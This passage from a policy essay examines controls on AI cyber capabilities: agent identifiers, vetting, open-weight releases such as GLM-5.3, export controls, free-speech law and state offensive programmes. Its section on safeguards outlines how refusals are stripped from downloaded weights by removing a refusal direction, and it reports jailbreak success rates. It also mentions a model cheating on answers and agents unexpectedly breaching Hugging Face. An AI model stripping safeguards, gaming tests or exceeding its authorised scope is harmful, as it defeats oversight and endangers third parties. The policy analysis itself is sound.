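All these measures identify the paying customer. When an AI agent contacts a website or logs in to a server, the owner of the site or server usually cannot tell who sent it, or even that it is an agent. Researchers in AI governance have proposed identifiers that would link each agent to a responsible person or company.

In a typical design, the company or person who runs the agent registers with an issuer. The issuer provides a digital credential, signed with a secret key so that nobody can forge it. The agent presents the credential whenever it contacts a service, which checks the signature, decides what the agent may do and keeps a record. If something goes wrong, investigators take the record to the issuer and ask who is responsible. Some versions build on OAuth, the standard that lets an app act for a user without knowing the user's password.

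This would have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI did not want to hide its agent, and a credential in the portal's logs would have let Australian officials trace the break-in to OpenAI in June, if they had noticed it. Instead, they depended on an email that arrived in September.

An attacker would leave out the credential or steal someone else's. Websites could refuse agents without one, but an agent can control an ordinary browser and appear to be a person. An intruder who logs in with an employee's password looks like the employee. Identifiers would therefore help most with accidents and careless operators. They could also make hostile agents a little easier to notice once most legitimate agents carried a credential.

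The policy researchers who defined the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA) want customer identification rules to address AI agents too, because an agent might open accounts by itself. Their wider plan has four layers. Developers and governments would delay the spread of these systems by protecting model weights from theft and giving defenders access to new capabilities first. They would defend likely targets, with special help for hospitals and utilities that cannot afford much security. They would detect hostile agents by sharing technical signs of their presence and setting up decoy systems. Finally, they would disrupt active operations by cutting off the agents' computing power, money and network connections.

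The researchers offer these measures as starting points, since nobody has yet tested most of them against a real HACCA, and they don't expect any single one to be reliable. Identity checks at the large cloud companies, for example, would not stop a HACCA from buying processors in shops, signing contracts with small suppliers or breaking into other people's cloud accounts.

Their analysis also suggests that stricter checks on people could encourage attackers to build more autonomous systems. Operators who set up the servers themselves run a greater risk of exposure, which gives them a reason to leave that work to the agent.

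### False names and stolen accounts

In the 2021 consultation, some respondents predicted that identity checks would fail because attackers were too experienced to be caught. Criminals can buy stolen identities or pay strangers to open accounts. Evading the checks is even easier for spies, because their own government can give them genuine passports in invented names.

OpenAI has made stolen accounts harder to use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must pass a government ID check and that, since 1 September 2026, members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey. The passkey is a secret key that stays inside a physical device, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. Members who refuse to use one return to standard access.

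A passkey protects a person's login, but it would not have stopped the activist who worked entirely with stolen API keys, because software must be able to use those keys without a person present. A provider can still limit a key to certain network addresses, cap its spending and respond when a key previously used to summarise invoices is suddenly used to scan networks.

The checks are weak against a patient intelligence service. They work better against people with less time and money, and they make large operations more expensive for all attackers, who have to replace the identity or stolen key behind each banned account.

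### Privacy and private gatekeepers

Identity checks and monitoring mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. A dissident may have good reasons to rent a server without giving a name, and a hospital may not want an AI company to keep records of its requests. Stored copies of passports are also a target for thieves. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed whether collecting this information is lawful, but not whether it is wise. It argued that European and Californian privacy law either did not protect the information it wanted or had exemptions that allowed companies to collect it.

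Providers can reduce the intrusion by asking for more information only from customers who want more access. OpenAI's programme works roughly this way, since only people who need its permissive models have to apply for trusted access. Agent identifiers could also protect privacy if the issuer kept the name and gave websites only a number. Providers of rented servers can't separate customers as easily, because the same cheap machine can store family photographs or control an attack.

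Private companies also decide who gets access. OpenAI considers it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises objective criteria and automated checks instead, but it writes the criteria itself. Anthropic's first partners included two of the world's largest security companies, while their smaller competitors had no access to the model. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* favours rules on cloud services, APIs and identity over controls on chips, but warns that American AI policy too often confuses national security with protecting incumbents.

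Handing the decision to the government would not clearly be an improvement while its standards are secret. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the June order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so nobody can assess whether an organisation qualifies. The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Published criteria could bind companies as well as officials, especially if rejected applicants received reasons and could appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker. Publication would also help impostors pose as qualified organisations, though they can already guess most of the criteria.

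### Defenders who cannot get in

Even after its expansion, Project Glasswing had about 200 members. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Those left out include small software projects that large companies depend on, and organisations that attackers favour because their security is poor. If attackers get comparable models before these defenders do, restricted release will have given the attackers an advantage.

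Several measures soften this. Anthropic has released a product that uses its public models to scan code and suggest fixes, and it plans to give vetted organisations the stronger capabilities for specific defensive tasks. The White House order directs officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate how flaws are found and fixes distributed.

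The clearinghouse may matter more than access to the model. A rural hospital does not write its own software and probably employs nobody who could check a list of 500 suspected flaws. It needs its suppliers to find and repair the flaws, and then it must install the updates. Giving the suppliers early access is therefore a sensible substitute for giving it to the hospital. This does little for independent researchers, who have the skill to use the model themselves but no large employer to vouch for them.

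### Moving to more lenient companies

If American cloud companies check their customers, attackers can go to companies that don't. Some respondents to the Commerce Department's consultation feared that honest foreign customers would leave too. American providers would then lose revenue, and American investigators would lose sight of the servers. A common standard among the main hosting countries would limit this, but some government will always tolerate or profit from hosts that don't check their customers.

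Attackers who move from a large American cloud company to a host like Aeza are easier to spot and block. Traffic from the large company blends in with that of millions of ordinary businesses, and few organisations could block it without cutting off services they need. A hospital loses nothing by blocking every address that belongs to such a host. Many of these attackers therefore relay their traffic through hijacked home routers and office computers, which works but gives them another network to build and maintain.

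Operators can escape model providers' checks more easily, because they can download a model and run it on a hosting company's servers. The companies that can still act then have the least information about what the operator is doing.

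## What published model weights do to each control

Anthropic stopped the 2025 campaign by closing accounts. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that option permanently, because it can delete the file from its own page but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. It also cannot see what they do with the model or make them install a safer version if researchers discover a new jailbreak.

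The best evidence on how much publishing weights affects these controls comes from Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After that, anyone could download the weights.

### Safeguards after a download

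The reporters Baptista and Chen say that Z.ai screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, so the trained refusals are the only one of these protections that comes with the weights.

Users can also remove those refusals. One way is to retrain the model on examples of it complying with requests. Another is to erase the part of its internal activity that leads it to refuse. In many language models, a single direction in that activity, r, largely determines whether the model refuses. If x is the activity at some step and r has length one, replacing x with x − (x·r)r removes that direction and leaves the rest unchanged. A user can make this change permanent by editing the weights. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research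 from May 2026 showing that people can quickly strip safeguards from open-weight models.

Getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards hardly requires such treatment. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic did so between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but others have found much the same. GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated attacks that Irregular asked it to carry out, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found the earlier GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however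 robust.

### Tests of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues also compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7 per cent). Blanco (2026) repeats these counts in *GLM-5.3*. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's, so this test doesn't show which model is better.

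Irregular's simulated attacks were longer and had many steps that depended on each other. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of the 13 attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined. A model that has memorised the original can spot the altered lines much more easily, so its score probably overstates how well it would do on private code. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code, so the problem is less serious when comparing models.

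Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, reports a similar improvement and says that both models have the same base. All the gains came from post-training, in which a developer trains an existing model further on particular kinds of task. Z.ai deliberately included vulnerability-finding tasks in GLM-5.3's post-training.

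### Why estimates of the lag differ

The lag of an open-weight model is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that did equally well. Fasano and colleagues report that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.3 in September and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Estimates of lag vary with who measured it and how. The main ones come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's separate evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

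| Source | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber capability | 4 months on narrow tasks, 7 on simulated networks |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | An index of cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
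| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | 4 to 5 months, counted from Mythos Preview's announcement |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. AISI got both of its figures from the same group of models, which were closer to the leaders on short tasks than on long attacks. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, so a test of exploits would show it at its best.

Closed models also improve in jumps, and Mythos Preview was a large one. GLM-5.3 roughly matched it on Anthropic's test, which gives a lag of less than five months. A lag of six or seven months, counted back from August, would instead match GLM-5.3 to closed models from January or February, well before Mythos Preview came out. If a model falls just short of a big jump, its nearest match may be a much older model, so a small difference in score can add two months to the lag.

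The measured lag also depends on the closed model chosen for comparison. Most attackers never had access to Mythos Preview, and developers have unreleased models that are better than anything on sale. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and beat Fable 5, which was only two months old, so on that test alone it did not lag behind Fable. However, a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that the cyber skills of Kimi K3, released in July, were significantly below those of the newest leading models.

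AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. A government estimating how long defenders have should plan for about four months on exploits and perhaps seven on whole intrusions, because overestimating the time does more harm than underestimating it.

### What remains of each control

A capability licence can only work before publication. The official who grants it would have to judge what the model could do after someone had removed its refusals and built a better harness, and could not correct a mistake later. Further training makes that judgement even harder. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, and by August Z.ai had turned the same base model into GLM-5.3, a much better attacker. Another developer with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same thing. An official who cleared GLM-5.2 on its test results would also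 have allowed the release of most of what went into GLM-5.3.

Compute limits can still delay the next model, but a published model is already trained, and a single attacker needs little hardware to run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has also released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a version with 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it fits in the memory of three H200 chips, whose combined performance is about 0.4 per cent of the threshold in the November rule on data centres.

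Vetting can't control who uses a model once its weights are published, but it still keeps attackers away from better closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to keep vetting users of their strongest cyber capabilities, whereas Z.ai vetted its partners for two weeks. The benefit of vetting is therefore roughly the gap in capability between the best closed model and the best open one, which shrinks whenever a developer publishes a model like GLM-5.3.

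Publishing a model's weights weakens controls on hosting the least, because the attacker still needs a machine to run the model on and often rents it. Many attackers will not run the model themselves, because paying for an online service is easier. The operator in Zhuhai used DeepSeek's own service although DeepSeek publishes its weights. Companies that sell access to open-weight models can see their customers' requests, so a rule could require them to screen for attacks. Careful attackers would instead run the model on rented servers, where the hosting company sees far less.

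### Export controls and bans on foreign models

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A useful chokepoint would have to be something developers or attackers still need, or a decision they have not yet made. That includes chips for training the next model, large amounts of rented computing power and the decision to publish, but not a file that thousands of people have copied.

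American law currently makes it difficult to control the decision to publish model weights. The Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions, and the withdrawn US rule on model weights had a similar exclusion. BIS could change the regulations, but that would mainly affect American developers, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

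The Chinese government has more direct power over those developers, but its draft catalogue would give new open-source releases automatic licences. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called both for more open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable.

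Officials in Washington have discussed punishing the developers. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", Uren reports. Suppliers need a licence to provide certain American goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. This restricts what a listed company can buy, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading what the company has published. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and still released GLM-5.3.

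A ban on using foreign open-weight models would go further, and Uren argues against it because American companies have good reasons to use them. It would also do very little to prevent attacks, because someone willing to break into a hospital's network would ignore it. The ban would mostly affect people who obey the law. A government might still keep foreign models out of sensitive systems for fear of hidden faults, but that is a different risk from attackers using the models.

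Controls on American open-weight models have a similar weakness. Just Security objects that such controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check their users, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. It proposes deciding model by model instead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority. That could give honest users an alternative to Chinese models, but attackers would still choose whichever model helped them most.

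### Licensing weights and free speech

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are official bans on expression before publication. The closest precedent is a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission. According to a Lawfare essay, a district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, so the question was never finally settled.

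The court had stressed that people can read source code, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, but they still class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Another essay in Lawfare argues, by contrast, that language models have a clear claim to being pure speech because of how developers make them and what they contain, and that courts should apply their strictest test to laws restricting them.

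Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the answer is unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. These would help the government as well as developers, since without them a court could strike down the whole system just when officials needed it.

The Supreme Court described suitable protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Within a short fixed time, a censor had to either approve a film or go to court and prove that the ban was justified. A similar rule for weights might give officials 30 days to test a model and then require them to justify any ban to a judge. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied until further notice and had no such limits. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual court review, so Congress would probably need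 to write a separate law for weights.

The First Amendment can protect readers too. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda addressed to them. If weights are speech, a ban on downloading GLM-5.3 could fail for similar reasons.

### The defenders' case for open weights

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading hosted models. It had to send them real attack commands and exploits, and the models' safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so none of the data had to leave the company. According to Hugging Face's account, which Uren quotes, the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and identified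 the stolen credentials in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face makes money from open models, but the problem it describes is real. Vetting the company in advance might have prevented the refusals, but it would still have had to send sensitive data to another company during an emergency. Because analysing logs requires less offensive skill than writing exploits, the example better supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available than publishing every more capable successor.

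Cost matters most to defenders with small budgets. In August 2026, the security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8 on Semgrep's own vulnerability detection benchmark and cost much less to run. Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, the groups that restricted programmes tend to leave out. The lower cost also helps attackers, who don't have to pay for repairs as defenders do.

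Open weights also help independent testers. Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3, and anyone could look for faults in it without Z.ai's permission. The provider of a hosted model decides who can test it without safeguards, and can change the model between tests. The developer of an open-weight model cannot replace the copy a researcher has already examined.

### Counting the value of delay

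Governments can't stop the spread of these skills by controlling one model or one company, but they may be able to slow it. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly concludes that controls on China's technology in general can delay progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Whether a delay outweighs the drawbacks depends on how defenders use the time.

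Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview in April, almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights became public at the end of August. That lead helped only with flaws that users have since patched. If the partners repaired 1,000 flaws a month, including installation, a four-month lead would remove 4,000 flaws from attackers' reach and a seven-month lead would remove 7,000. The disagreement over the lag would therefore amount to 3,000 flaws. The repair rate is invented, but doubling it would help as much as doubling the lead.

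Some of those flaws would have been found anyway. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models. A fair count would include only the flaws that attackers could not have found with their existing tools, and would subtract the harm to defenders who had to wait for access.

Slow updates remain a problem even with a long lead. When Firefox's developers repair a flaw, the fix can appear in the public source code before users receive it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Every new fix gives attackers another opportunity, which only faster updates can shorten.

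By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but a month is a short time, and attacks with a downloaded model are unusually hard to attribute. Anthropic knew which model the spies used in 2025 because it could see their requests, whereas the victim of an attack using GLM-5.3 would usually see only the commands.

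A direct test would be to run GLM-5.3 on the April and August versions of the same programs, with the same harness and budget, and count how many exploitable flaws had disappeared. Comparing programs that Anthropic's partners had checked with similar ones they had not would help separate the effect of early access from that of ordinary maintenance. Researchers would also need to find out how many users had installed the August versions. Until someone does this, the case for delay rests mainly on the thousands of flaws that partners found early. A few months' delay seems useful for software whose makers can repair it quickly, but it does almost nothing to protect hospital equipment that nobody updates.

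## States' own offensive programmes and the position of allies

Rules on capabilities, chips and cloud accounts restrict companies and their customers. Many of the governments that write these rules also run offensive cyber programmes, which the rules do not seem to restrict.

That objection is slightly too broad, because one state's controls can restrain another state's hackers. The 2025 espionage campaign was a state operation, and it lost access to its AI model when an American company closed the accounts it was using. But few of these controls limit the government that issued them.

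### What the rules leave out

The EU's AI Act explicitly exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work (*Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act's preamble justifies this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by public international law, which already governs military and defence matters (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

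A European intelligence service could therefore run a semi-autonomous offensive system without having any duties under the Act. If the police used the same system against a ransomware gang, the exclusion would not apply, because law enforcement is not national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction currently matters little for hacking tools, because the Act would impose few duties on them anyway.

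In August 2026 the United States went beyond exempting its own agencies and invited private firms to take part in offensive operations. A presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), sets up a programme in which vetted American companies can break into and disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. President Trump argues that these groups run sustained fraud campaigns against Americans and that the government has made too little use of private companies' skills.

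A company in the programme can gather threat information from private clients or public agencies and then propose an operation. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security review each proposal, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The departments can demand a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. If an operation goes beyond its approved limits, for instance by reaching a computer in the United States, the company must stop and report it. The two officials must not approve operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

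The memorandum defines surveillance operations as access without the owner's authorisation. Such access would be illegal under ordinary computer-crime law, but here the government's authority replaces the owner's consent, much as a warrant lets police enter a house.

Possible targets include any foreign group that commits cyber crime against American interests, unless the group is part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that sometimes works for a foreign spy agency would therefore be a permitted target, and that agency might see the operation as more than law enforcement.

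Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. The Pentagon had already agreed in May to use models from OpenAI, Google and other companies on classified systems. In June, press reports suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA to use Mythos for offensive operations. That month the Commerce Department also barred foreigners from access to Mythos 5, citing the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain it. These two policies are consistent if the aim is to keep a powerful tool from rivals rather than to prevent its offensive use.

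The programme may turn out to be small. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, considers the memorandum an important signal to adversaries but thinks much depends on whether companies are willing to take the risk. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies able to act at scale will accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks.

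### International law on state operations

The EU's exclusion relies on international law to restrain governments. At the United Nations, states agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that international law applies to what they do in cyberspace. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, applies that law to software that pursues a set goal without direct or real-time human control. It treats such software as a tool that people use, so autonomy doesn't excuse the state behind it. Whether an operation is legal depends mainly on its effects in other countries.

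Suppose that the government of state A had ordered the attack on the hospital in state C:

| Rule | What it forbids | The attack on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Force against another state, except in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's approval | Probably a violation if patients died as a result; doubtful if the hospital only lost its records for a day |
| Non-intervention | Coercing another state over matters it is free to decide for itself | A violation if A wanted to force C to change a policy, but probably not if A only wanted the ransom |
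| Sovereignty | Interfering with another state's territory or government functions | Disputed |
| Law of armed conflict | Attacking civilians or hospitals, among other things | A violation, but only if A and C were already in an armed conflict or the attack started one |

Lawyers disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break, or only a principle behind other rules. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that it is only a principle, so an operation that involves neither force nor coercion does not break a separate rule of sovereignty. France said in 2019 that it is a rule, and that a state could violate French sovereignty by penetrating French systems. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, also treats sovereignty as a rule, though the experts could not fully agree on how much damage an operation must do to break it.

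This dispute could affect the American programme. If a contractor wipes a gang's rented server in state B without B's permission, that counts as an act of the United States, because the government directs it. The United States has then probably violated B's sovereignty on the French view, but it has probably broken no rule of international law on the British view, since it has not coerced B into anything.

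The main concern in the Australian paper is automatic "hack-backs", in which defensive software strikes the attacker's systems in another country. The software would have to determine who was responsible, how serious the attack was under the law, and what response would be necessary and proportionate. In the hospital case, it would trace the attack to the rented server and might hit a hosting company in B, a country that had no part in the attack.

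The paper considers planned offensive operations simpler because their planners generally know the expected effects in advance. Stuxnet partly supports this. It damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, as its makers intended, but also spread to many computers they had not targeted. An agent that chooses its own route is less predictable. In July, for example, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's production systems, which nobody at OpenAI had planned.

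Just Security warns that a similar loss of control during a government operation could harm bystanders or even lead to a military confrontation. It recommends that officials test AI agents on realistic simulated networks before adding them to the American programme, monitor them live, and be able to shut them down. Existing US policy on autonomous weapons would not require any of this because it expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

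### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding.

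The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind.

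Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text was cut back on the final night of the conference. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and these limits. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

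Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover hacking. UN guidance describes these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. People usually choose the targets of semi-autonomous cyber operations, so these operations would fall outside that description even if the treaty extended to software. The UN's separate talks on cyberspace have largely not covered autonomy.

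### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, software vulnerabilities and hackers for hire. About 100 countries have bought such tools, according to British intelligence figures in Panagiotopoulos (2026), *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse*. Only 27 countries have signed the UK government's non-binding *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025).

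On 11 November 2026, 14 governments endorsed a second set of guidelines, this time for companies. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 43 countries attended the conference, and that the 14 included the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. The guidelines contain no penalties, and the French foreign ministry said they do not challenge uses that states consider legitimate for national security, defence or fighting organised crime.

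Governments are the main customers for offensive cyber tools and also license their export, so they could enforce the Pall Mall Process's industry guidelines by refusing to buy from companies that ignore them. There is little sign so far that they are doing this. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, a report by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2026), found little evidence that countries had changed their behaviour after signing the code for states. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said there is no clear way to track what countries do at home. Civil society groups had wanted compulsory kill switches, which the guidelines do not require.

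An essay in Lawfare argues that the process should also cover tools that states develop themselves. AI makes that gap more important because a government can build its own harness around an open-weight model without a spyware company, and a standard for such companies would not apply to that government.

### Checking compliance

If the major powers agreed to limit their own offensive systems, each would want to check that the others were complying. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Missiles are large and kept in known places, and a country needs a factory to replace them, so inspectors could count them and each side could use satellites to watch for new ones.

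No inspection can prove that a second copy of a harness does not exist. Finding one would not prove much either, since penetration testers use similar software. An inspector can count missiles without disabling them, but an inspector who sees a zero-day can get the flaw fixed or use it. States would therefore have good reason to refuse such inspections even if they intended to keep their promises.

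Data centres are easier to check, because inspectors could count the chips and work out the most computing the site could have done. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also occasionally save a record of the weights they were training. The owner would later hand over the history of the training run, and inspectors would repeat parts of it to see whether the records matched. If inspectors knew about the data centre, this could reveal an undeclared training run on the scale of a leading model, but not whether the model was for defence or attack.

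Attacks would be much harder to find this way than training runs. A site with 29,000 H200 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of its work, the work of 290 chips would remain unexplained. At the rate worked out above, one attempt at AISI's simulated network attack takes eight chips three days, so 290 chips could complete about 12 attempts a day (290 ÷ 8 ÷ 3). Location checks built into the chips would not help, because the chips would be where they should be.

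Promises about conduct are easier to check than limits on possession. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their international obligations. When somebody attacks a power station, the victim can investigate without inspecting the attacker's computers. The victim still has to show which state was responsible, which is difficult but has been done.

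### Allies after June

The June directive cut off defenders in allied countries along with everyone else. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports widespread disruption during the short period without Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later in June, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners the government had approved.

The people SC Media UK interviewed were mostly worried about future orders like this one. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer, contrasted the order with chip controls, which generally set out restrictions in advance so that companies can plan. Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the company IO, said many businesses depend on a handful of model providers and have rarely tested how they would cope without them.

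Woodward and Rogoyski, two University of Surrey researchers, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that access to the best AI models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the United States and China can withdraw it within days, even from allies. They describe this as a future danger, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A hospital that has not installed last year's updates would gain little from three more weeks of access to Fable. But an outage during a major attack could do real damage, and Britain plans to rely on these models more. Its National Cyber Security Centre has launched Cyber Shield, an initiative to use frontier AI in national defence.

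Woodward and Rogoyski think very few countries can build their own leading AI model. The cost of training one grows by a factor of two to three and a half every year, so keeping up with the leaders would cost between 8 and 43 times as much after three years. Two countries also control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind such models. Woodward and Rogoyski consider it more realistic for countries to control how they run models, along with their own data and rules. They propose combining this with guaranteed access to foreign models, open-weight models as a backup, shared regional projects, investment in skilled people, and better basic security.

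These measures protect against different risks. British servers would not have helped in June, because Anthropic's weights were not on them. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept working, though it might have been less capable. In July's joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The test measured attack, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the models would defend.

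Woodward and Rogoyski find this backup more capable and more exposed to politics than people commonly assume. If the model is Chinese, Beijing could restrict the next version, or Washington could punish the developer or discourage allies from using its models. Guaranteed access to American models would be more useful, but the United States would have to promise not to cut allies off even when it believed the danger was urgent. A narrower promise might be easier to keep, such as notice before a shutdown or continued access for a few named defenders the ally had already vetted.

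### Non-proliferation or advantage

How far allies can rely on such promises depends partly on what the controls are for. Governments may want to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, which is the aim of the missile regime, or to preserve a lead over their rivals.

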